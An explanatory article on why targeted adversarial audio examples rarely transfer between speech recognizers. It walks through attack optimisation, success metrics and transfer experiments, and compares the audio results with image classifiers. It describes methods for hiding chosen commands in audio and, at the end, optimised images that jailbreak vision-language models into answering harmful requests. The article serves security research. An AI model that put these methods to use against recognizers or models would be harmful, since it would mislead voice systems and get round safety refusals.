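# Why targeted audio adversarial examples transfer poorly between speech recognizers

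## What is a targeted audio adversarial example, and when does it transfer?

A speech recognizer, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, turns recorded audio into text. Most current recognizers are neural networks, and as with other neural networks, a tiny, carefully chosen change to the input can change the output completely. A targeted audio adversarial example is a recording that an attacker has altered in this way so that a recognizer outputs a sentence the attacker chose. That sentence is the target text, and the small signal the attacker adds is the perturbation. A listener still hears the original speech or music, perhaps with a little hiss.

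Image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture, have the same weakness, which was discovered earlier and is better known. A picture altered to fool one classifier often fools others too. This is called transfer, and it matters for security because an attacker can prepare the picture on a model they own and then use it against a model whose inner workings they cannot see. Speech recognizers mostly resist transfer. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems that includes its own experiments, found that perturbations made by gradient-based optimisation almost never carried over from one recognizer to another, even when the two had the same architecture, training data, settings and random seed. Any explanation of this failure must also fit the results of *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), which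 reported perturbations that did carry over, at least in large part, between recognizers with similar pretraining.

### From one second of sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, usually 16,000 per second for speech. The recognizer cuts this list into short frames, which overlap in most systems. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) worked with Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recognizer, which produces 50 frames per second, so a new frame starts every 320 samples.

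A front end then reduces each frame to a vector of features. Older systems mostly use MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), a compact, hand-designed description of the frame's spectrum. Others use a log-mel spectrogram, which records the energy in each frequency band on a logarithmic scale, or convolutional layers that learn filters from the raw waveform.

The neural network then computes, for each frame, a probability for every symbol in a small alphabet, typically the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a special "blank". The second of sound becomes a table of 50 by 29 probabilities. Taking the most likely symbol in each frame gives a string of 50 symbols, far more letters than anyone can speak in a second.

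Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) shortens that string by merging repeated symbols and then dropping the blanks (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*). If an underscore stands for the blank, "hh_e_ll_loo" becomes "h_e_l_lo" after merging and "hello" after the blanks are dropped. The blank between the two l's keeps them from merging into one. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, illustrates the raw output for "hello" as "hheellllo", but the rule applied strictly would shorten that to "helo" because no blank separates the l's.

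CTC is also a training method. Training transcripts give the words of a recording but not which frame belongs to which letter. The CTC loss handles this by adding up the probabilities of all alignments, which are the frame-by-frame labellings that collapse to the right text.

Many systems use beam search instead of taking the most likely label in each frame. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts and ranks them, often with a language model that scores how plausible the words are. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the network alone produced "bostin" and the language model corrected it to "boston". The search also produces a ranked list of runners-up, which researchers can use to check whether a failed attack came close.

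### Three families of recognizer

The experiments on transfer draw on recurrent CTC models, transformer CTC models and encoder-decoder models.

DeepSpeech is the standard example of a recurrent CTC model. In the original design by Hannun and colleagues, the first layers process each frame together with a few neighbours on either side. A recurrent layer then passes over the recording in both directions, carrying state from frame to frame, so the label at each frame can depend on the whole recording. Mozilla's version, which most of the attack papers use, takes MFCCs as input instead of the original's spectrograms and has a more elaborate recurrent unit called an LSTM.

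*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) drops both the hand-designed features and the recurrence. Seven convolutional layers turn the raw waveform into a vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from a window of 400 samples. The vectors then go through a transformer, a network in which every position can draw directly on every other, and a last layer turns the result into character probabilities for CTC. Most of the novelty is in the training. During self-supervised pretraining, the system hides stretches of unlabelled audio, and the network learns to tell the true content of each hidden moment from a set of decoys. A shorter stage called fine-tuning then trains the network on transcribed speech, and ten minutes of it can be enough for a usable recognizer.

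*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) kept this architecture but changed the pretraining task. A clustering algorithm sorts the frames of the training audio into groups, and the network learns to predict the group of each hidden frame. In both designs, the convolutional front end stays frozen during fine-tuning, so two recognizers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network have identical front ends, even if they learn from different transcripts.

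Whisper, by contrast, is an encoder-decoder recognizer, with no blank symbol and no label for each frame. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Its encoder always takes a 30-second log-mel spectrogram with a frame every 10 milliseconds, and the system pads shorter recordings to that length (*WhiSQA*, 2025). The first layers halve the window's 3,000 frames to 1,500 positions (*DiCoW*, 2025). A one-second clip therefore fills 100 of the 3,000 frames, and the rest is padding.

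The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the rule as

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, h,\, c)$$

where $y_i$ is the next token, $y_{<i}$ the tokens so far, $h$ the encoder's representation of the audio and $c$ a short prompt that sets the language and the task. One wrong token early in the sentence changes the conditions for every token after it.

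### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker wants the quietest perturbation that makes the recognizer output the target text. Stated like that, the problem is hard to solve by computer, because the condition "the output equals the target text" either holds or fails and gives no hint about which way to move. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with a quantity that changes smoothly, the loss that engineers use to train recognizers in the first place. In the slightly simplified form that Olivier and colleagues use, the attack looks for

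$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| < \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original recording, $\delta$ the perturbation, $f$ the recognizer and $t$ the target text. The loss $L$ is small when the recognizer gives the target text a high probability. The next term penalises the perturbation's overall energy with weight $c$, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any single sample can change. For a CTC model, $L$ is the negative logarithm of the target text's probability, summed over all its alignments. For Whisper, the natural choice is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the target's tokens.

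The attack uses the same kind of optimisation as training, but it adjusts the recording while keeping the network's weights fixed. At each step, the optimiser computes how a small change in each audio sample would affect the loss, then shifts all the samples slightly in the direction that lowers it. This requires a gradient through every stage of the recognizer, including the front end, which researchers had long found difficult to obtain for MFCCs. One second of audio contains 16,000 samples to adjust, while the target text fixes at most 50 labels, so there is plenty of room for a solution and probably for many different ones.

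Versions of the attack differ mainly in how they limit the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner start with a loose cap and tighten it each time the recognizer outputs the target text, so they end up close to the faintest perturbation that works. Olivier and colleagues keep the cap fixed. In their experiments on small recognizers, Abdullah and colleagues drop the cap and keep only the energy penalty, so that the same attack can be applied to every architecture they test.

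Carlini and Wagner's attack was the first that could make a speech recognizer transcribe an existing recording as any chosen sentence. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* calls it the first targeted attack on speech recognition models, which slightly overstates its novelty. An earlier method called Houdini was also targeted, but it could only reach phrases that sounded similar to the original. Other researchers had produced hidden voice commands by synthesising new audio, but they could not modify a given recording. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of speech, chose ten wrong sentences at random for each, and produced the exact target text every time. They also altered classical music so that it was transcribed as speech, and altered speech so that it produced no transcription. Longer targets needed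 a louder perturbation, by roughly 0.1 decibels for each extra character.

These recordings were fragile, however. Random noise too faint to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech stopped the recognizer from producing the target text, and so did playing the recording through a loudspeaker into a microphone. Carlini and Wagner could make a perturbation survive synthetic noise, but only by making it about 10 decibels louder.

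The usual measure of loudness in this literature is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}$$

Higher values mean a quieter perturbation. Olivier and colleagues worked at about 30 decibels on average. At 30 decibels, the perturbation has a thousandth of the speech's energy, since $10 \log_{10} 1000 = 30$. Its typical amplitude is about one thirty-second of the speech's, because energy grows with the square of amplitude. At 20 decibels the perturbation has a hundredth of the speech's energy, and at 40 decibels a ten-thousandth.

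Carlini and Wagner's own figure, a mean of −31 decibels, compares the highest peak of the perturbation with that of the recording, so it is not simply the other figure with the sign reversed. A steady hiss and a single burst can have the same peak but very different energies, so converting one figure into the other requires the audio.

### Source model and receiving model

To compute the gradients, the attacker needs white-box access, meaning access to the recognizer's weights. The model that supplies the gradients is the source model, which many papers call the surrogate or the proxy. The attacker can then play the finished recording to a different recognizer, the receiving model. The objective above does not include the receiving model, so if that model also outputs the target text, it is because the two models respond similarly to the perturbation.

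Targeted transfer means that the receiving model outputs the target text even though nobody adapted the perturbation to that model. Untargeted transfer is much weaker, since the receiving model only has to transcribe the recording wrongly. Carlini and Wagner give the example of "test sentence" coming out as "test sentense", which counts as an untargeted success but is of very little use to an attacker. They also found that a single step along the gradient, which needs little computation and works on images, could cause a wrong transcript but could not produce a chosen one, even on the source model.

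Papers do not always distinguish these two kinds of transfer. In *SoK*, Abdullah and colleagues say an example transfers if it was made to fool model A and model B also misclassifies it. That definition would cover both kinds, but their experiments count only examples that produce the target text. "Transferable" in a paper on audio attacks may therefore mean only that the attacks raise the error rate. Some attacks repeatedly query the receiving model and adjust the recording based on its outputs. These can work without access to the model's weights, but they are not evidence of transfer because they adapt the perturbation to that model.

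Carlini and Wagner did not test whether their recordings transferred. They listed it among the open questions.

### What counts as success

The strictest test requires the transcript to match the target text exactly. Carlini and Wagner used it on the source model. Abdullah and colleagues used it for transfer in *SoK*, and also checked whether the target text was among the receiving model's ten most probable transcripts, which would reveal an attack that had nearly worked.

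Other papers give partial credit, based on the word error rate (WER). This is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a transcript into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. The character error rate (CER) does the same with characters. To score a targeted attack, Olivier and colleagues use the target text as the reference and subtract the error rate from one. They set negative scores to zero, because a long, wrong transcript can have an error rate above 100%.

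One of the target texts in *SoK* was "what is the weather today". Suppose the receiving model outputs "what is the whether to day". The two sound almost the same when read aloud. Turning one into the other takes three word edits against a five-word target, but only three character edits against a 25-character target.

| Measure | Score of the near miss | Score to expect from an unrelated sentence |
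|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Failure | Failure |
| Target text among the ten most probable transcripts | Depends on the other nine candidates | Almost always failure |
| One minus WER | 40% | Low, but above zero when short words coincide |
| One minus CER | 88% | About 15 to 20% |

The same recording thus counts as a failure in one paper and an 88% success in another. Averages are also ambiguous, because a transfer rate of 50% can mean that half of the recordings produced the exact sentence or that every recording produced roughly half of the words. An attacker who wants a voice assistant to carry out a command would much prefer the first.

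Formatting can distort all of these measures. Whisper was trained on raw internet transcripts and outputs capitals and punctuation, while the CTC models above output plain letters. Unless the text is standardised first, Whisper could produce every word of the target and still fail an exact match. Radford and colleagues found that standardising formatting lowered the measured WER by up to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk such as a space inside contractions.

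The scores in the last column of the table matter when a study reports weak transfer. Olivier and colleagues measured a CER of about 80 to 85% between two random sentences, since any two stretches of English share many letters in roughly the same order. An attack with no effect could therefore score 15 to 20%, so they count only results above 20% as a partial success. This range is not a firm floor, since some pairs of models in the same paper score only 2 to 8%. The transcripts and targets may have differed in length. An attack with no effect scores lower at the word level, but one coincidental match can sharply raise the score of a short sentence. For example, "he left the house early" scores 20% against "what is the weather today" because both contain "the".

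The rate of transfer by chance is easier to calculate for recognizers that choose among only a few words. Abdullah and colleagues ran many of their experiments on small models that recognize the spoken numbers one to nine, and counted a transfer when both models output the target number. A receiving model that picked numbers at random would output the target about 11% of the time.

Untargeted success scores are also above zero even without an attack. Olivier and colleagues define untargeted success as the WER against the correct transcript, capped at 100%, so it includes the mistakes a recognizer makes on clean speech. One multilingual model in their comparison has a WER of 21.7% on unaltered recordings, so it would score about 22% with no perturbation.

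## How rarely do targeted examples transfer between speech recognizers?

Until 2020, most of the evidence on transfer came from small side experiments. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) ran the earliest for *Houdini*. They used a recognizer similar to DeepSpeech to make untargeted perturbations, then played the altered recordings to Google Voice on an Android phone. Google Voice transcribed the unaltered recording of "Her bearing was graceful and animated" almost correctly, but it transcribed the altered one as "Mary was grateful then admitted". They concluded that adversarial examples transfer between speech recognizers as they do between image classifiers. However, they printed only two cases and gave no error rate for a larger set. They also could not have learned much about targeted transfer, because Houdini worked for few target texts.

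Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested targeted transfer in *CommanderSong*. They hid commands in songs, using the open-source recognizer Kaldi as the source model, and tried three of them on two products from the Chinese company iFlytek. "Open the door" and "good night" worked every time on both. "Airplane mode on" had a success rate of 66% on a transcription service and 0% on a phone app. Elsewhere in the paper, the success rate is the share of words recognized correctly, so 66% may mean that the service recognized two of the three words.

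These perturbations were loud because Yuan and colleagues had built them to survive being played through a loudspeaker. The recordings of this type with a reported SNR were below 2 decibels, so the perturbation had more than 60% as much energy as the song. Even so, none of the several recordings they tried worked on DeepSpeech. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ten of their recordings until DeepSpeech produced the command too, and Kaldi still recognized the command. This is not transfer, because each recording was fitted to the two models in turn. When Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) followed the same steps in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, their recordings fooled only DeepSpeech.

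Zeng and colleagues also looked at more similar recognizers. Versions 0.1.0 and 0.1.1 of Mozilla's DeepSpeech have the same architecture, but they transcribed an adversarial recording of "I wish you wouldn't" differently. The older version transcribed it as "a sight for sore eyes", and the newer one as "I wish you live". Changing a single setting in Kaldi stopped the *CommanderSong* recordings from working.

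They mainly wanted to detect attacks by comparing the transcripts of two or more recognizers, but their detector also gives an indirect estimate of transfer. They collected 2,400 attack recordings, all of which fooled version 0.1.0. If one of these had transferred to a second recognizer, the two transcripts would have matched and the detector would have missed it. In one test, the detector caught at least 99.83% of the recordings when version 0.1.0 was paired with each of version 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. At most four of the 2,400 can therefore have transferred to any one of these three.

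### The DeepSpeech experiments

For their survey *SoK*, Abdullah and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind earlier attacks. Most of those who used gradient-based methods had not tested whether their examples transferred and expected that they would not. The survey's appendix provides the missing systematic test.

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine DeepSpeech recognizers on LibriSpeech, a public collection of read audiobooks, and reached a WER of 8%. The training data and settings were the same for all nine. Only the random seed differed, which is the number that determines a network's random starting weights. The setup imitates an attacker who knows everything about how the receiving model was trained except the seed. They then removed that difference too, by training again with the same seed. (The text mentions nine further models of this kind, the table captions only one.)

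The researchers took 98 recordings from LibriSpeech's test set that every model transcribed correctly. This choice favours transfer, since the recordings resemble the training data and were easy for every model. The eleven target texts included "take a picture", "transfer money to my account" and "the fault dear is not in our stars". The researchers ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 1,000 steps on each recording and saved several versions along the way. Some were faint, and the source model output the target text with low confidence, while others were louder and had a confidence above 0.9. This produced 17,243 examples, ranging from 1,086 for "browse to evil website" to 2,253 for "open the door".

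None of the targeted examples made a receiving model output the target text, whether or not that model shared the source model's seed. The target text was never among a receiving model's ten most probable transcripts. Even models trained with the same seed differ slightly, because arithmetic on graphics processors is not exactly repeatable during training.

The particular attack might have caused the poor transfer. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the faintest perturbation that works, so its examples can easily fail on a slightly different model. Abdullah and colleagues therefore repeated the test with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. PGD takes many small steps along the gradient, keeps the perturbation under a fixed cap after each one, and can continue well after it has succeeded. They set the cap at 5% and kept only examples with a confidence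 above 0.9.

The table lists 304,261 PGD examples across nine target texts. Its stated total of 239,968 leaves out the 64,293 examples for "open the door". None of the 304,261 transferred to any model, with the same seed or a different one.

### When the target is the source model's own runner-up

Most of these target texts had nothing to do with what the speaker said. To find out whether transfer was possible at all, Abdullah and colleagues chose the easiest targets they could think of, which were the transcripts that the source model ranked second and third for each recording. In their example, the second-ranked transcript for "Mary had a little lamb" might be "Mary belittled a lamb".

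| Target text | Transfer, low-distortion examples | Transfer, high-distortion examples | Target among the receiving model's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model's second-likeliest transcript | 6.5% | 40% | 68% |
| Source model's third-likeliest transcript | 3% | 31% | 63% |

Targeted examples can transfer between nearly identical recognizers, but even then most attempts failed, and the transfer rate for the fainter examples was half as high just one place down the ranking.

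Abdullah and colleagues argue that high distortion helps because it moves a recording further past the decision boundary, the border between recordings that a model transcribes differently. Twin models have slightly different boundaries, so a recording that has only just crossed the source model's boundary may not have crossed the receiving model's. A recording well past the source model's boundary is more likely to have crossed both.

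A simplified calculation shows why this helps with a runner-up and not with an unrelated sentence. Let $g$ be the amount by which the target text trails the correct transcript on the clean recording, measured as a difference in log-probability, and suppose it is the same for both twins. The perturbation improves the target's position by $s$ on the source model, but only by $\rho s$ on the receiving model, where $\rho$ is less than one because the attack fitted the perturbation to the source. The attack works on the source model once $s > g$. It transfers only if $\rho s > g$, which is the same as

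$$s - g \;>\; g\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right)$$

The left side is the target text's lead on the source model. If $\rho$ is one half, that lead must be as large as the original deficit. A confidence of 0.9, read as the probability of the whole transcript, corresponds to a lead of at least $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. That is enough for a runner-up that started 2 behind, but far too little for an unrelated sentence that started 100 behind. By this measure, even the "high-confidence" PGD examples were barely past the source model's decision boundary. The numbers are invented, since Abdullah and colleagues measured neither $g$ nor $\rho$, and in practice $\rho$ may well fall as the attack exploits more of the source model's peculiarities.

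The figures in the table may also overstate how much of the perturbation's effect transferred. Abdullah and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same loudness, and any loud disturbance might shift a recognizer from its top-ranked transcript to a close alternative. The top-ten column is even weaker evidence of transfer. Two models with the same training probably share many of their lower-ranked candidates, so the target text may often have been in the receiving model's top ten before the recording was altered.

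### How much the zeros prove

All of the more than 300,000 attempts failed, but they were far from independent, so they are weaker evidence of a negligible transfer rate than that many independent failures would be. The 17,243 examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack come from 1,078 combinations of recording and target text, about 16 for each, and some are snapshots of the same optimisation a few steps apart. The PGD examples come from the same 98 recordings, with about 345 for each combination.

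A common rule of thumb is that if an event never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 17,243 trials, that limit is about 0.02%. If only the 98 recordings count as independent trials, the limit is about 3%. The true rate is probably well below 3%, because every target text failed on every recording. The experiment shows that transfer is rare, but not whether the rate is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

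Success also required an exact match, so "open the doors" would have counted as a failure. The top-ten check makes such near misses unlikely, because the candidates from a beam search tend to be small variations on one another. A model whose best guess was "open the doors" would very probably have had "open the door" on its list. The check cannot detect a receiving model that transcribed only one or two words of a longer target. Abdullah and colleagues report no error rates for the transferred recordings, so their experiment does not measure partial transfer or how often the perturbations caused other mistakes.

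The biggest limitation is that all the models were DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failure to transfer to "some inherent property of ASRs", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one recurrent CTC design.

### Other recognizers

Two later studies tested other architectures and measured target WER, which is the WER against the target text. A value near 0% means the attack succeeded, and one near 100% means almost none of the target text appeared in the transcript.

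In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues compared DeepSpeech 2 with a transformer encoder-decoder recognizer built with the Espresso toolkit. They trained both on LibriSpeech and used an attack that hides the perturbation under louder parts of the speech. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), Olivier and Raj used Carlini and Wagner's attack on LSTM and transformer recognizers, also trained on LibriSpeech.

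| Study | Source model | Receiving model | Target WER on source | Target WER on receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Żelasko and colleagues | DeepSpeech 2 | Espresso transformer | 5.1% | 102.3% |
| Żelasko and colleagues | Espresso transformer | DeepSpeech 2 | 4.0% | 99.5% |
| Olivier and Raj | LSTM with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder, same encoder | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Olivier and Raj | Transformer with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 0% | 95.8% |
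| Olivier and Raj | LSTM with CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.6% | 108% |

Each study used only about 100 recordings per attack, but the results agree with the DeepSpeech experiments. They also show that the target text did not transfer even in part, which exact matching could not detect. The third row is the most surprising, because the two models share encoder weights and differ only in how they turn the encoder's output into text. Untargeted perturbations did transfer between them, raising the WER to 121%.

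Żelasko and colleagues found that the perturbations could still increase the receiving model's errors. Those made on DeepSpeech 2 raised the Espresso model's WER against the true transcript from 4.4% to 17.9%, so it still got most of the original words right. Those made on the Espresso model raised DeepSpeech 2's WER from 10.9% to 81.2%. They suggest that loudness may explain the difference, since their attack needed a much stronger perturbation on the Espresso model. Results with fainter untargeted perturbations support this explanation. Under the same loudness cap, perturbations made on DeepSpeech 2 raised its WER to 46.4%, while those made on the Espresso model raised it only to 13.7%.

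### Speech denoisers

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between speech denoisers, which turn a noisy recording into a cleaner one and produce no text. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, they made the output of four denoisers unintelligible by adding perturbations that most listeners could not reliably hear. They then ran each model's attack recordings through the other three.

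They scored the outcome with STOI, an automatic measure of how intelligible speech is compared with a clean original. The table shows how much each denoiser changed the STOI of the recording it received. The average change without an attack is about +0.04, a slight improvement.

| Source model | Demucs | FullSubNet+ | FRCRN | MP-SENet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | −1.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
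| FullSubNet+ | 0.05 | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| FRCRN | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.99 | 0.08 |
| MP-SENet | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −1.25 |

The attacks severely damaged the output of the denoisers they were made for (the diagonal), but the other denoisers worked about as well as usual. The attacks did not transfer between three published checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) of Demucs either. Schwarzer and colleagues then tried to improve transfer by allowing louder perturbations and optimising them on two of the checkpoints at once. The third checkpoint's output got slightly worse but stayed intelligible.

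These attacks were untargeted, so they should transfer more easily than targeted ones, and a denoiser has no CTC, text decoder or sentence to match. Poor transfer in audio therefore does not require any of these, although they may make it worse in recognizers. One possible reason for the poor transfer is the strict limit on loudness. Schwarzer and colleagues note that an earlier study of denoisers found transfer with perturbations that people could hear.

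### Exceptions and objections

Olivier and Raj also found an exception among wav2vec 2.0 recognizers, which share a method of self-supervised pretraining. The target WER after transfer was 48 to 91%, so part of the target text often came through. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) more directly challenges the view that targeted examples rarely transfer. It attributes poor transfer to the attacks and reports that five of ten commands transferred once the perturbations were more robust.

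Fine-tuned models may be another exception. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that *CommanderSong* had worked on iFlytek because the company's recognizer was a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. Their only evidence was iFlytek's earlier use of Kaldi, but newer work makes the idea more plausible. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations made on the public versions, at an SNR of at least 27 decibels, raised the average WER of the fine-tuned ones from 16.4% to 92.6%. The effect persisted with up to 1,000 hours of fine-tuning data. The study tested only untargeted attacks, so it does not show that a targeted example would still produce its chosen sentence on a fine-tuned model.

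## Do image classifiers really behave differently?

Papers on speech attacks usually present image classifiers as the opposite case, where adversarial examples transfer well. Abdullah and colleagues contrast near-zero transfer between speech recognizers with a rate near 100% for image models. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, also describe a "remarkable difference". They suggest that speech depends more on context and gives recognizers more irregular decision boundaries.

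The image results vary more than this contrast implies. Making a second classifier give some wrong answer is fairly easy, but in early experiments on large models, the attacker's chosen answer rarely transferred. Researchers now report higher rates, which depend heavily on the attack and the pair of models.

### Any wrong label, or one in particular

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first large study of both kinds of transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and gave each a target label far from the true one, such as "sea lion" for a pug.

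Liu and colleagues found that 61 to 95% of the images made on one network also fooled another when any wrong label counted. When the second network had to output the target label, only 0 to 4% succeeded, averaging about 1.6% over the 20 pairs of networks. The same images always worked on the network they were made on. Stronger distortion did not help, and no pair exceeded 10% even when the target could appear anywhere in the second network's top five labels. In 2016, large image classifiers behaved much like the speech recognizers in the DeepSpeech experiments.

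To find the reason, Liu and colleagues mapped how each network labelled a two-dimensional slice of the space around one photograph. The region that a network labelled correctly had almost the same outline for all five, so a change that moved the image out of that region on one network usually did so on the others. Beyond that region, the next label differed between networks, and no slice contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels. An untargeted attack only has to cross a border that the networks share, while a targeted attack has to reach a small region that may be somewhere else on another network. One photograph cannot establish this explanation, but the gradients support it, since those of different networks were almost perpendicular for most images.

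They then optimised each image against four networks at once and tested it on the fifth. The target label now transferred to GoogLeNet in 11% of cases, to VGG-16 in 24% and to the ResNets in 38 to 46%. The ResNets were fooled most often, probably because the four source networks for each one included the other two ResNets. These images were also more distorted than those made on one network, although distortion alone had not improved transfer before.

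### What better attacks changed

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that targeted transfer had looked harder than it was because researchers stopped their attacks too early. Most had used 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for an untargeted attack. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps on 1,000 images and changed the loss function.

The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the target label's probability $p_t$. The network computes that probability from raw scores called logits. If $z_t$ is the target's logit, the two losses have these gradients:

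$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{cross-entropy}}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

Once the source model assigns the target a probability $p_t$ close to one, the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes, and the attack stalls with the image only a little past the model's decision boundary. The logit loss maximises $z_t$, so it keeps pushing the image further past that boundary. The extra distance favours transfer, as it did for the louder DeepSpeech examples.

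When attacks built on ResNet-50 were transferred to DenseNet-121, the two losses had similar success rates after 20 steps, at 27% and 29%. After 300 steps, cross-entropy reached 43% and the logit loss 72.5%. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit attack and got 71.8%. The attack randomly resized and padded the image at each step, which Zhao and colleagues found important for keeping the perturbation from fitting only the source model.

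Two later works report further gains. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adds a round of fine-tuning to the finished perturbation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than 100 attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. L2T, which transforms the image before computing each gradient, had the highest targeted rates from a single ResNet-50. On every undefended receiving model in their table, it beats the attack they name as the best. The following rates all have ResNet-50 as the source model.

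| Study | Attack | Target label on VGG-16 | Target label on an Inception network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cross-entropy, 100 steps | 1% | 1% (GoogLeNet) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | 17.3% | 2.4% (Inception-v3) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | 30.4% | 4.1% (Inception-v3) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Logit loss, 300 steps | 62.7% | 9.4% (Inception-v3) |
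| *Two Heads Are Better Than One* | Cross-entropy with fine-tuning | 60.2% | 13.6% (Inception-v3) |
| Wang and colleagues | L2T, 300 steps | 80.5% | 79.4% (Inception-v3) |

L2T also reached 42 to 94% on four vision transformers, whose architecture is quite unlike ResNet-50's. Targeted adversarial examples therefore do now transfer between large image classifiers, often at high rates.

The rows come from different set-ups, and small changes matter a lot. The logit attack reached 22.8% on VGG-16 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, against 62.7% in the original study by Zhao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues tested each technique largely on its own, while Zhao and colleagues combined the logit loss with three other techniques, which may explain most of the difference. The choice of source model matters too. In the original study, the logit attack never exceeded 13% with VGG-16 as the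 source, or 6% with Inception-v3.

Classifiers trained on adversarial examples still resist targeted attacks almost completely. All but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against such a model. The exception is listed at 45%, which is so close to the usual untargeted rate on the same model that the entry may be a mistake.

### Ten handwritten digits

The figure of 100% for images comes from an appendix by Abdullah and colleagues. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST handwritten digits and attacked them with a basic iterative method under two caps on the perturbation. Every targeted example transferred, regardless of the cap or the number of steps. Targeted transfer between their similarly sized spoken-digit recognizers reached 42%.

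This comparison between two toy systems is informative. In both cases, the networks had about 250,000 parameters and chose among nine or ten answers. The image attack even worked under a cap, unlike the audio attack. But the two experiments differed in architecture, data and attack, so they don't show whether sound itself makes transfer harder. Abdullah and colleagues found reason to doubt that it does, because images of digits fed through the speech pipeline transferred less well than audio. The appendix also omits the number of images and the success rate on the source model, so it is unclear how many examples the 100% covers.

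MNIST is a much weaker stand-in for image classifiers in general. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, while a typical ImageNet network takes about 150,000. ResNet-50 has around 25 million parameters, a hundred times as many as the digit networks. A random wrong guess hits the target 11% of the time with ten classes, but only 0.1% of the time with 1,000. Zhao and colleagues left MNIST out of their study because targeted transfer is known to be much easier there. Abdullah and colleagues shrank their speech recognizers to make transfer easier, because full-size ones gave 0% transfer whatever they changed. A comparison that accounts for size and complexity in speech should do the same for images, rather than treat MNIST as representative of all image models.

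*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer counterpart to the DeepSpeech twins. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18, differing only in the random seed, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They optimised a single perturbation to move 20 images from one class to a chosen other class. It worked about as well on the other copies as on the source models, or slightly worse. This is strong targeted transfer, but the test was lenient. There were only ten classes, and a perturbation that has to work on 20 images is less likely to depend on the details of one. The smallest cap on the perturbation was also 0.25, which would be a quarter of the full brightness range if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

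### When an image has to produce sentences

An image classifier picks one label, whereas a speech recognizer writes a sentence. The most similar image model in that respect is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and writes an answer token by token. Researchers have tried to make pictures that "jailbreak" these models, getting them to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

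Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 models. They optimised each picture with the same kind of loss as in an attack on Whisper, with a whole written reply as the target. They made pictures on 30 different models, one model at a time. Every picture jailbroke the model it was made on, but none worked on any other, even when the two models shared a vision network or a language model. Pictures optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

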